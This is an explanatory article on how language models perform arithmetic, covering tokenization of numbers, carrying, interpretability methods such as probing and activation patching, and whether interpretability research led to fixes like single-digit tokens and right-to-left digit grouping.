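# How language models do arithmetic, and whether finding out helped to fix it

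## What does a language model have to do to add two numbers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "226 + 68 =", a good one predicts 294, even though no programmer gave it a rule for addition. It learned whatever procedure it uses during training, when an optimization algorithm adjusted billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the procedures a trained network uses. Arithmetic is a good test case because a model could add with a proper algorithm, a store of memorized sums, or something messier in between, and examining the network's internals ought to reveal which. Engineers have tried to make models' arithmetic more accurate by changing how models split up, order and represent numbers, sometimes with very large gains. Whether the interpretability findings led to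 these fixes is a historical question, and it is hard to judge without knowing what happens inside a model when it adds.

### One sum, from text to answer

Most current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 has its own token, so "226 + 68 =" becomes four tokens: 226, +, 68 and =. (Many older vocabularies handled numbers much less regularly.) The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The token for 226 has no built-in relation to those for 225 or 227, so any information its vector carries about the number's size or last digit comes from training.

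The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard picture of this stage. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions by taking it from the residual stream at one token and adding a transformed version at another. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at 226 can't contain anything about 68, but the vector at the equals sign can contain information about both. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which fires on some inputs and, when it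 fires, adds its own fixed vector to the stream.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities. If it has added correctly, 294 has the highest probability.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this flow in Llama3-8B on four-token prompts of this form, covering all four basic operations. The first MLP layer does some processing of the numbers and the operator at their own positions. Just a few attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, each from a single position. From about layer 16 onward, the MLP layers at the equals sign raise the score of the right answer. Most of the calculation therefore happens at the equals sign, in the second half of the network.

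### Lining up digits and carrying

That sum was easy in one respect: each number fitted into one token. Longer numbers spread over several, and the model needs a procedure that works across them. Suppose for simplicity that every digit is a token. Count columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the two digits in column i aᵢ and bᵢ and the incoming carry cᵢ, with c₀ = 0. The schoolbook method is then

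sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, and cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, otherwise 0.

The model has to find aᵢ and bᵢ before it can apply the formula. In 8302 + 57, it has to add the 2 and the 7, but the 2 is the fourth digit of its number and the 7 is the second. Positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position, ordinarily marks the position in the whole text, not within a number. Each token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when the model processes the 8 in 8302, it can't determine whether the 8 stands for thousands or millions. It can work that out only at later positions, once the remaining digits are available.

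Carrying is a separate problem because carries move from right to left, while a model usually writes the answer from left to right. For example, 4567 + 5432 is 9999, but 4567 + 5433 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. A child adding on paper avoids this difficulty by starting at the right. A model that writes from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

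Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 add up to 10 or more and always produce a carry, 45 add up to 8 or less and never do, and 10 add up to exactly 9 and produce a carry only if one arrives from the right. A carry can therefore pass through several columns only if each of them adds up to 9, and each additional column makes this ten times rarer. A method that looks only one column to the right, and assumes no carry if that column adds up to 9, would get about 65 percent of sums of random ten-digit numbers entirely right. Looking two columns to the right raises this to about 96 percent. A model can therefore score very well on random problems with a method that fails on 4567 + 5433, so a high average score is poor evidence that it has learned to add in general.

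Evidence from real models suggests that lining up digits can cause more errors than carrying. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 on additions with numbers of seven to nine digits and found no trend in accuracy as the number of carries rose. The number of carries is not the same as the distance a carry has to travel, so this result doesn't rule out carrying as a source of errors. Most failures came where the token boundaries in the answer didn't line up with those in the numbers being added. With the digits regrouped so that the boundaries matched, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of 1,300 problems. In 24 of those it was off by one, nearly always in the last digit of a token, which is where a carry from the next token would land.

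### Answering at once and answering in steps

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains in its introduction for non-experts that each run of the network produces one token. The run uses only the weights and the text so far, so Llama3-8B has the same 32 layers for the first digit of a twelve-digit sum as for 2 + 2. When a model answers immediately, it has to work out all the carries that affect that first digit in a single run.

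If the model writes out its steps, no single run has to work out more than one column. The model can write the units column, then the carry, then the tens column, and later runs can use each result because it is in the text.

Singh and Strouse tested whether extra tokens help simply by giving the network more runs. They padded their problems with spaces and separators, but this did not close the gap. When the model instead restated the problem with its digits regrouped before answering, accuracy rose nearly to the level of problems given in the better form, so the content of the written tokens made the difference. Models that reason at length or pass the sum to a calculator avoid much of the difficulty for the same reason, but the work on internal mechanisms mostly concerns answers given at once.

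### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, its internal vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes were highly accurate only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 on. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that the model uses it, as the field review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. The probe may also compute the answer itself. This is a serious risk in arithmetic, because a probe with access to both operands could learn to add them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses one safeguard, the control task, which a probe can solve only by memorizing, so a probe that does well on it is too powerful to trust.

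The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding step to a middle layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The method needs no training, takes little compute, and gives readable output, but it is only an approximation. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information later layers depend on may not show up as a top-ranked token.

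Activation patching tests whether a component of a model has a causal effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues ran a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measured how much probability moved from 158 towards 38. If it moves, that component affects the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the direction of copying matters. Suppose the output needs both component A and component B. Copying a good value of A into a failing run then does nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a bad value of A into a working run breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, the results are reversed. Copying good values therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying bad values tests whether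 it is necessary. Both tests cover only the kinds of prompt that the researcher tried.

Researchers ablate part of a model, usually by overwriting its activation with zeros or an average, to see what stops working. Nikankin and colleagues overwrote everything outside their proposed arithmetic circuit with averages and measured the correct answer's score on a scale where the intact model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged out gets 0. The circuit alone got 0.96. This is good evidence that they found the right parts, but it doesn't show what those parts compute. Ablation can make a part look less important than it is, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

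No single method is enough to establish how a model adds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, sets a sensible standard of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

### Why the order of discovery matters

Many people do this work for safety reasons. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that reverse engineering models would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of powerful future models. But people may also be able to use an explanation of how a model works to improve its performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, lists capability gains among the field's risks, and in 2023 safety researchers argued over whether to keep publishing everything.

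The case for caution in publishing is that far more people work on making models capable than on making them safe, so a finding useful for both will mostly serve capabilities, and nobody can take back a publication. Some proposed showing the riskier results only to a trusted circle at first. Their opponents replied that alignment is hard enough to need many researchers and outside criticism, that secrecy would badly harm the field, and that most advances in AI had come from rough intuition and trial and error, with little help from a detailed understanding of networks. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it was still weak, in which case it had probably done little for safety either. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who supports the field, lists several improvements to models that he credits to it but says that he still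 has no safety success to point to.

One of his examples also sharpened the argument in 2023. State space models are alternatives to the transformer that compress past text into a state of fixed size, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why these models performed worse than transformers at language. They borrowed two small test tasks from Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. On the induction task, two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent, while attention scored 100. They then designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing abilities. H3 also scored 100 percent, and it nearly closed the gap with transformers on ordinary text.

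A story like this is easy to tell afterwards about almost any invention. Four tests help to check it, and they apply equally well to arithmetic:

1. Dates: did the finding come out before the fix?
2. Citations: does the paper that introduces the fix cite the finding?
3. Stated motive: do the authors of the fix say that the finding prompted it?
4. Counterfactual: would the fix probably have appeared anyway?

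The tests differ in strength. A finding cannot have prompted work that came before it, but many earlier findings had no influence either. A citation may be only a courtesy. A stated motive is much better evidence, though authors write their introductions last and tend to make their path to the result look neater than it was.

The dates, citations and stated motive all support the claim that interpretability influenced H3, although Fu and colleagues also name linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less computation, as an inspiration. Whether H3 depended on that influence is doubtful. The researcher Lawrence Chan, discussing a later model in the same line called Mamba, gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks before. He also conceded that his earlier reassurance, that such advances were very unlikely to improve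 frontier models, "feels substantially weaker now". *Mamba-3 Part 1*, by the developers of that model family, reports that a descendant of H3's mechanism for remembering the previous token became a core part of most strong models of this type, though Mamba-3 itself drops it. It also names RWKV-4 as another early user of the idea without mentioning any influence from interpretability, which is some reason to think the idea was already circulating among model designers.

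Whether interpretability helped to fix arithmetic also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes the improvement of positional encodings, which he describes as guided by interpretability "in a broad sense". That sense would cover nearly any careful study of a model's failures, including that of Singh and Strouse, who used OpenAI's public interface and did not examine activations. For arithmetic, it is more useful to limit the term to findings about the mechanism inside the network, as distinct from patterns in its mistakes.

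## Why did model builders give each digit its own token?

One of the simplest fixes for arithmetic is to give each digit its own token, so that 8302 becomes the four tokens 8, 3, 0 and 2. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) used byte pair encoding (BPE), which cuts numbers into irregular pieces. Google's PaLM (2022) and Meta's LLaMA (2023) used single-digit tokens instead.

### How byte pair encoding cuts up numbers

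BPE builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. The procedure is a form of compression and treats digits like letters, so a string of digits gets its own token if it occurs often enough in the sample. Singh and Strouse checked every three-digit string against GPT-3's vocabulary. Nearly all multiples of ten had a token, but the other strings followed no clear pattern, so 710 may have a token while 711 has none.

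In *bpe blues +* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist examined how GPT-2's tokenizer splits the numbers from 0 to 9999 when they follow a space. All the one- and two-digit numbers are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45 percent are single tokens and the rest are pairs, but the pairs don't all split in the same place. For example, 485 becomes 48 and 5, while 495 becomes 4 and 95. Most four-digit numbers are pairs too, although 2500 is one token and 4761 is three (4, 76 and 1). A missing space can also change the result. The tokenizer splits 362 into 3 and 62 after a space but keeps it whole without one.

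In 3500 + 4500, for example, the tokenizer splits 3500 into 35 and 00, and 4500 into 4 and 500. To add the hundreds column, the model needs the last digit of 35 and the first digit of 500. It receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn from its training text that 35 ends in 5 and that 500 begins with 5. It also has to work out that 35 means thirty-five hundreds here, since the same token can mean thirty-five elsewhere. If each digit had its own token, the model would still have to line up the columns, but it wouldn't first have to learn which digits make up hundreds of different number tokens.

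### Early evidence against irregular tokens

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues tested how much information about a number's value its vector contains. They trained probes on vectors from several pretrained models to pick the largest of five numbers, recover a number's value, or add two numbers. The probes were trained on 80 percent of the integers in a range and tested on the remaining 20 percent, so memorizing individual numbers would not have helped.

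Vectors built from a number's characters gave the best results. BERT, a Google model that splits numbers into pieces much as BPE does, did badly on large ranges. For numbers up to 9,999, the probe on BERT's vectors found the largest of five only 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the splitting caused this, because two numbers of similar value can split very differently. They didn't test this by changing BERT's tokenizer, but it fits their finding that a character-based network with random, untrained weights was surprisingly competitive. Much of the advantage of using characters seems to come from having the digits available.

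Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, changed BERT's tokenizer to give each digit its own token. They turned BERT into GenBERT, a model that could write out answers, and trained it on a million synthetic problems, including sums such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21. GenBERT got more than 96 percent of new problems right. A version with BERT's usual tokenizer did not learn the task.

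Geva and colleagues provide the best evidence that research on model internals led to single-digit tokens. They argued that computing a number's value from its digits should be easier for a model, and cited Wallace and colleagues for the point. The date and the stated motive also fit. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) later also cited Wallace and colleagues when it adopted digit tokens, and gave the example of another model, RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps 520 whole but splits 521 into 5 and 21.

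Wallace and colleagues still deserve only limited credit for the fix. They measured what information the vectors contained rather than how a model adds, and their explanation for BERT's weakness was an informed guess. Digit tokenization would probably have appeared without them, since *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) traces it to work by Spithourakis and Riedel in 2018, a year before the probing study.

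In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist made the same complaint without any probing. After inspecting the tokenizer's output, he concluded that improving on BPE would be the first thing to try in a new GPT. He also raised a fair doubt, since GPT had become very good with words even though BPE hides their spelling just as it hides the digits of numbers.

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), Nogueira, Jiang and Lin tested whether the way numbers are written affects how well a model learns to add. They trained T5, a Google language model, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?", using only 1,000 examples per run, and changed nothing but the number format. In ordinary notation, T5 barely learned to add two-digit numbers and scored zero on numbers with five or more digits. Putting spaces between the digits, which forces the tokenizer to treat each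 digit separately, raised accuracy a great deal, though it fell back to zero at 15 digits.

That second failure probably happened because the model still had to count digits to find each one's column. When Nogueira and colleagues also wrote each digit's place value next to it, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy stayed close to 100 percent up to 15 digits. Giving each digit its own token therefore solved only part of the problem. With enough training data, every notation reached at least 97 percent, so models can still learn addition with irregular tokens, but much more slowly.

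Nogueira and colleagues cited Wallace and colleagues as one of four earlier works that noticed such tokens suit numbers badly. But their own study tested how the written form of numbers affects accuracy. They explained the problem with common-sense reasoning about place value. If the tokenizer splits 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, the model has to learn that a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two.

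By the end of 2021, separating the digits was a minor detail that could go in a footnote. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) taught models to write out the steps of long addition on a "scratchpad" before answering. They put spaces between digits "to ensure that each digit is mapped to a separate token" and gave no further reason. Their results also show that the spaces were not enough on their own. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. The larger models learned to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest failed without it, despite the spaces.

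### From spaces to tokenizers

Spaces between digits help only if someone adds them to every number. The developers of a new model can instead build a tokenizer that always gives each digit its own token. In Singh and Strouse's survey of popular models, PaLM is the first with such a tokenizer, followed in 2023 by the first two generations of Llama and by Mistral. Many other models kept ordinary BPE for numbers, including DeepMind's Chinchilla in 2022 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in 2023.

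Singh and Strouse interpret the switch as an attempt to get rid of irregular splits, as Nye and colleagues had done with spaces. Maarten Bosma and Charles Sutton worked on both the scratchpad study and PaLM, so a direct link is plausible, but this evidence is only circumstantial. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues mention the decision in one sentence of *LLaMA*, without giving a reason or a comparison. One of them, Guillaume Lample, had earlier co-written a study of neural networks for symbolic mathematics, which Nogueira and colleagues list among the works that had recognized the problem. LLaMA's developers may well have known about it from their own experience.

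Neither case offers evidence that interpretability research prompted the choice, and some of that research came too late to have done so. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, described the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B two years after PaLM. Later developers have been more open about their reasons. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, says that numbers were split into digits to break them all up consistently and to improve the handling of numerical data. It adds that many other developers do the same, so by then convention was part of the reasoning.

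LLaMA soon gave the idea a striking demonstration. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, trained the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on about a million synthetic arithmetic problems. They chose LLaMA because of its digit tokens, citing Nogueira and colleagues, and compared how various models split the same string as it grows:

| Model | 748 | 7481 | 74815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 748 | 748, 1 | 748, 15 |
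| OPT | 748 | 7, 481 | 748, 15 |
| Pythia | 7, 48 | 7, 481 | 7, 48, 15 |
| LLaMA | 7, 4, 8 | 7, 4, 8, 1 | 7, 4, 8, 1, 5 |

Goat added two 16-digit numbers correctly 97.6 percent of the time without writing any steps, against 94.1 percent for GPT-4. When one number had 16 digits and the other had 8, Goat scored 97.1 percent and GPT-4 scored 9.4 percent. Liu and Low suggested that GPT-4's tokens might be the cause, since it splits numbers into three-digit groups from the left, and the groups in a 16-digit number don't line up with those in an 8-digit number.

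Liu and Low attributed Goat's success mainly to LLaMA's digit tokens, but these scores can't establish that, because Goat, unlike GPT-4, was trained on a million problems written for the purpose. A better comparison is with Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which Liu and Low trained on the same problems. All five did poorly, even on addition. But these models also differed from LLaMA in their original training, which could have contributed to their poor results.

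The contrast with Nye and colleagues' models, which failed at direct addition, also suggests that single-digit tokens help. LLaMA was trained from the start on numbers split into digits, while their models were trained on spaced digits mainly in the addition exercises. But LLaMA was also seven times larger than the biggest of their models and had far more practice problems. Only an experiment that changes nothing but the tokens can separate these causes.

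### Single digits against longer tokens

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch with tokens of one, two or three digits. They aligned the longer tokens by place value so that misalignment could not explain the results. The main models had 0.9 billion parameters, and each learned one task on numbers of up to eight digits: adding integers, adding decimals or multiplying integers. Single digits gave the best accuracy on all three tasks, with a large lead on numbers longer than those in training. Three-digit tokens did poorly. In further runs with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, longer tokens improved as the models grew, but at best matched single digits.

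One reason is that single-digit tokens give a model fewer sums to learn. There are 100 possible pairs of single digits but a million pairs of three-digit tokens, so a model that learned the sum of each pair as a separate fact would need 10,000 times as many facts with the longer tokens. Real models can find patterns that reduce this number, but they still have more to learn with longer tokens. Yang and colleagues also point out that number tokens occur about equally often, while a small set of common words covers much of ordinary text. A model therefore can't do well by mastering just the common number tokens.

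In Yang and colleagues' models, any benefit three-digit tokens had for longer numbers was too small to make up for their disadvantages. This counts against a suggestion by Singh and Strouse, who had noticed that GPT-3.5's carrying errors clustered at token boundaries. They reasoned that three-digit tokens might make longer numbers easier to handle, because a carry has to cross a boundary only at every third digit.

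These were small models trained on one task each, so the result may not carry over fully to a large commercial model. Nogueira and colleagues found that more data can make up for a bad notation, which is a reason to expect smaller differences in large models. Developers also have to choose a tokenizer early. When Yang and colleagues changed the tokenizer of Llama-3.1-8B after its original training, its performance dropped substantially. Even after further training on number problems, it did worse than the same model with its original tokenizer.

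Single-digit tokens also have a weakness, because no token represents the whole number and the model has to assemble its size from the digits. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* cites a test of a digit-based version of FLAN, a Google model, in which accuracy dropped by 10 percent when the numbers in the same questions were expressed in thousands.

A newer alternative is to give every number a single token, with a vector calculated from the number itself. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares one such design, BitToken, with single-digit tokens. The models learned many tasks together, and their calculations were scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers close to the right one. When each task was limited to at most a tenth of the training mix, both designs scored 0.965 on addition. BitToken did much better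 on division (0.983 against 0.550) and clearly better on multiplication, while single digits did much better on averages (0.779 against 0.381). The best representation therefore depends on the calculation, and the evidence for single digits is strongest for addition.

The main practical drawback of single-digit tokens is length. A twelve-digit number takes twelve tokens instead of the four it would need in groups of three, so the model needs three times as many runs to write it, and the number takes up three times as much of the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Salamandra's developers knew this and accepted it. The extra length hardly matters in ordinary prose, which has few long numbers, but it adds up in tables and financial reports.

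*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so numbers take fewer tokens and the model answers faster. OpenAI introduced this scheme with GPT-3.5. It avoids BPE's irregular splits, since every number of a given length splits in the same places, but the model has to learn 1,110 number tokens instead of ten.

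## Why does it matter from which end digits are grouped?

A tokenizer with a token for every string of one, two or three digits still needs a rule for cutting up longer numbers. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 starts at the first digit and takes three at a time, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Right-to-left chunking counts the groups from the last digit, as people do when they write 8,302,080. (The digits stay in their written order, unlike in reversed-digit formats, which put the last digit first.)

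Singh and Strouse illustrate the difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With right-to-left chunking, each token of the answer to 8302080 + 3529456 is the sum of the two tokens in the same column: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. In other sums a carry may pass from one group to the next, but the groups still line up.

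With left-to-right chunking, the answer's tokens don't line up with those of the addends (the numbers being added). The first tokens, 830 and 352, both represent ten-thousands. They add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the right. But the answer has one digit more than the addends, so its first token holds only 118. The 3 becomes the first digit of the second token, followed by two digits that come from 208 + 945.

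With left-to-right grouping, what a token stands for also depends on the length of the number. At the start of a seven-digit number, 830 stands for 830 ten-thousands, but at the start of a nine-digit number it stands for 830 million. Right-to-left groups always stand for units, thousands, millions and so on. Left-to-right grouping does always put the fourth digit from the left in the second token, however long the number is, and *IGC* (2025), a calculator module for Llama 3.1, relies on this.

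### Changing the grouping with commas

Singh and Strouse observed that developers had adopted several number tokenizers without agreeing on which was best. They suspected that left-to-right chunking might cause trouble. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens directly. Instead they wrote the numbers with commas. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so the tokenizer has to split 8,302,080 at the commas.

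The main test had 90 random additions, ten for each pairing of seven-, eight- and nine-digit addends. Each prompt included up to eight solved examples in the same format. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6 percent of the problems when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8 percent when they had commas. GPT-4 solved 84.4 percent without commas and 98.9 percent with them. With only one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5 percent without commas, so the eight-example setting is more favourable to left-to-right chunking, which is how the digits are grouped when there are no commas.

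Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, as in 8#302#080, worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas didn't help just because they are common in numbers in ordinary text. The padding tests showed that the extra tokens didn't help by themselves either. When the separators grouped the digits from the left, as in 830,208,0, accuracy was often lower than with plain numbers. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, apparently filling out the short last group.

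GPT-3.5 also recovered most of the lost accuracy when solved examples in the prompt taught it to restate the problem with commas before answering. It improved much less when the examples had commas only in the answer. The model could evidently convert one grouping into the other by writing it out, but it didn't do so internally while calculating.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) trained small, four-layer models on three-digit addition, varying separately whether the addends and the answer had one token per number or one per digit. How fast and how reliably the models learned depended mostly on the answer's tokens. The best runs show this less clearly. Splitting only the addends into digits gave 98.9 percent accuracy, splitting only the answer gave 98.6, and splitting neither gave 85.3. These findings don't really conflict with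 the GPT-3.5 result, because the experiment varied the size of tokens rather than the direction of grouping, and its models learned their answer format in training, whereas GPT-3.5 was given a new one in a prompt.

Larger models seem to cope better with left-to-right chunking. Singh and Strouse found as large a gap in later versions of GPT-3.5, a much smaller one in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a wider one in GPT-4 Turbo. They attribute this to scale, assuming that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. That is plausible, but OpenAI hadn't published the models' sizes, and their training may also have differed.

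### Where the errors fall

To find out what was going wrong, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 problems, 100 for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths. With left-to-right chunking, it correctly answered 844 of the 900 problems in which the answer was as long as the longer addend, but only 33 of the 400 in which the answer was longer than both addends, as in the worked example.

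In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the two addends had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up. GPT-3.5 got more than 90 percent of these 600 right, even if all 56 errors were among them. It could therefore handle misaligned addends, at least when their lengths differed by only a digit or two. GPT-4 did far worse when Liu and Low paired 16-digit numbers with 8-digit ones. GPT-3.5 had trouble when the answer was split into tokens differently from both addends.

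When GPT-3.5 failed on the 400 hard problems, it always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, apart from two answers that were invalid or had the wrong length. The fourth digit is the first digit of the second token, where the leftover 3 goes in the worked example. The seventh digit similarly starts the third token, but GPT-3.5 got it wrong only some of the time, so misalignment alone doesn't explain the pattern.

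OpenAI's interface also returned the five most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. For the second token of these answers, GPT-3.5's probabilities were almost as spread out as an even split among ten tokens. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model had computed the token's last two digits and picked the first nearly at random. The probabilities were just as spread out on the problems it got right, and its success rate of 8.25 percent was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing that digit.

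The 56 errors on the easier problems were different. In 53 of them, one digit was off by one, and in 51 of those, it was the last digit of a token. The correct token always had the second-highest probability, and the top two tokens together had most of the probability. As in its few errors on regrouped problems, the model had probably worked out everything except whether there was a carry from the next token.

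### Do error patterns count as mechanistic evidence?

Singh and Strouse concluded from GPT-3.5's mistakes that it was following a systematic but flawed procedure, much as cognitive scientists often infer how people think from the mistakes they make. They argue that a model that added by loosely matching a problem to similar ones in its training text shouldn't get the same digit wrong every time. They also checked whether GPT-3.5 was just substituting more common tokens. It did so in 56 percent of its errors with left-to-right grouping, which is too small a bias to explain the pattern.

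This is evidence about the mechanism, because any correct account of addition in GPT-3.5 has to explain why the model gets the fourth digit wrong but the three before it right. But all of it, including the token probabilities, comes from the model's outputs, and many different circuits could produce the same mistakes. Singh and Strouse wrote that the mechanism "remains unclear" and recommended their error patterns to interpretability researchers as a puzzle. The earlier circuit study that they cite, by Stolfo and colleagues in 2023, covered only numbers that fit in a single token, where the direction of grouping makes no difference. The fix therefore came from observed failures and ordinary reasoning about place value, not from findings about the inside of a model.

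A year later, *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gave a partial explanation based on models' internal activations. The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, using activations from just before each model wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. The probes identified the first digit accurately, the second less accurately, and the last less than 24 percent of the time. The researchers proposed that the models predict each carry by looking only one column ahead.

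They then tested Llama-3-8B, which uses three-digit tokens, on six-digit sums such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the tens column, two places from the thousands digit, also produces one. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like this, but not when the hundreds column produced a carry by itself.

In these sums the thousands digit is the last digit of the answer's first token, which is where GPT-3.5 made its off-by-one errors. A short lookahead would explain those errors well, and also why the number of carries made no difference, since many carries are easy to predict from the next column. But this part of the evidence again comes from Llama's answers, not its activations, and it doesn't apply to the fourth-digit failures, because every answer had as many digits as the addends.

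### Repeating the test on other models

Buckley (2024), a Google engineer writing on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's site, repeated the comma test on a wider range of models. Each model added 300 pairs of numbers between one million and one billion:

| Model | Plain numbers (% correct) | With commas (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3 | 97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68 | 98 |
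| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 98.3 |

Claude 2.1 used ordinary BPE for numbers, and the others grouped digits in threes from the left. GPT-3.5's score is much lower than the 75.6 percent that Singh and Strouse measured, but their error analysis predicts it. Two numbers drawn uniformly from this range add up to more than a billion about half the time, which makes the answer longer than either addend. If GPT-3.5 gets 8 percent of those sums right and 94 percent of the rest, its average is 51 percent. The size of the gap between the two groupings therefore depends heavily on which sums a test includes.

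Buckley also found that Claude 3 Haiku scored 99 percent on plain numbers. When he asked a Claude 3 model to copy "1000" but allowed only one number token, it returned 1 rather than 100, which suggests that Anthropic had switched to right-to-left chunking. Such a switch could explain the high score, but so could the many other changes in Claude 3.

With open models, researchers can change the grouping directly, without inserting commas. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 percent, even though all the model's training had used left-to-right groups.

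Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports a smaller gain from right-to-left chunking for the earlier Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 69.9 to 79.1 percent on addition, and no significant difference for the other three operations. In sums whose answer needed an extra token, right-to-left chunking did better at most lengths but slightly worse when the addends' length was a multiple of three.

The explanation that fits GPT-3.5 does not easily account for this. When two six-digit numbers have a seven-digit sum, left-to-right chunking misaligns the answer with the addends, so under that explanation accuracy should be low. But six-digit addends split the same way from either end, so only the answer's format differs, and Llama 3 did slightly better with the left-to-right format it had learned. At other lengths, left-to-right chunking leaves a short token at the end of each addend, and Llama 3 did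 worse with that chunking. Short final tokens may therefore have been a bigger problem than misalignment for Llama 3, even though GPT-3.5 usually handled them.

A similar cycle appears in GPT-5. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of equally long numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5, which also groups digits from the left, was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Short final tokens can explain this cycle, but overflow into an extra digit can't, because it happens about equally often at every length. Bie and colleagues also found that models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign the two numbers more often overall. Groups of three may help a model keep very long numbers aligned, as long as the groups are full.

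### Training with right-to-left groups

All these tests changed the grouping for a model that had already been trained. Singh and Strouse called for a "gold experiment" that would train the same model on the same data with different number tokenizers, though they thought it too expensive for academics. They also thought it would be hard to make fair, because a model with three-digit tokens is trained on more data for the same number of tokens.

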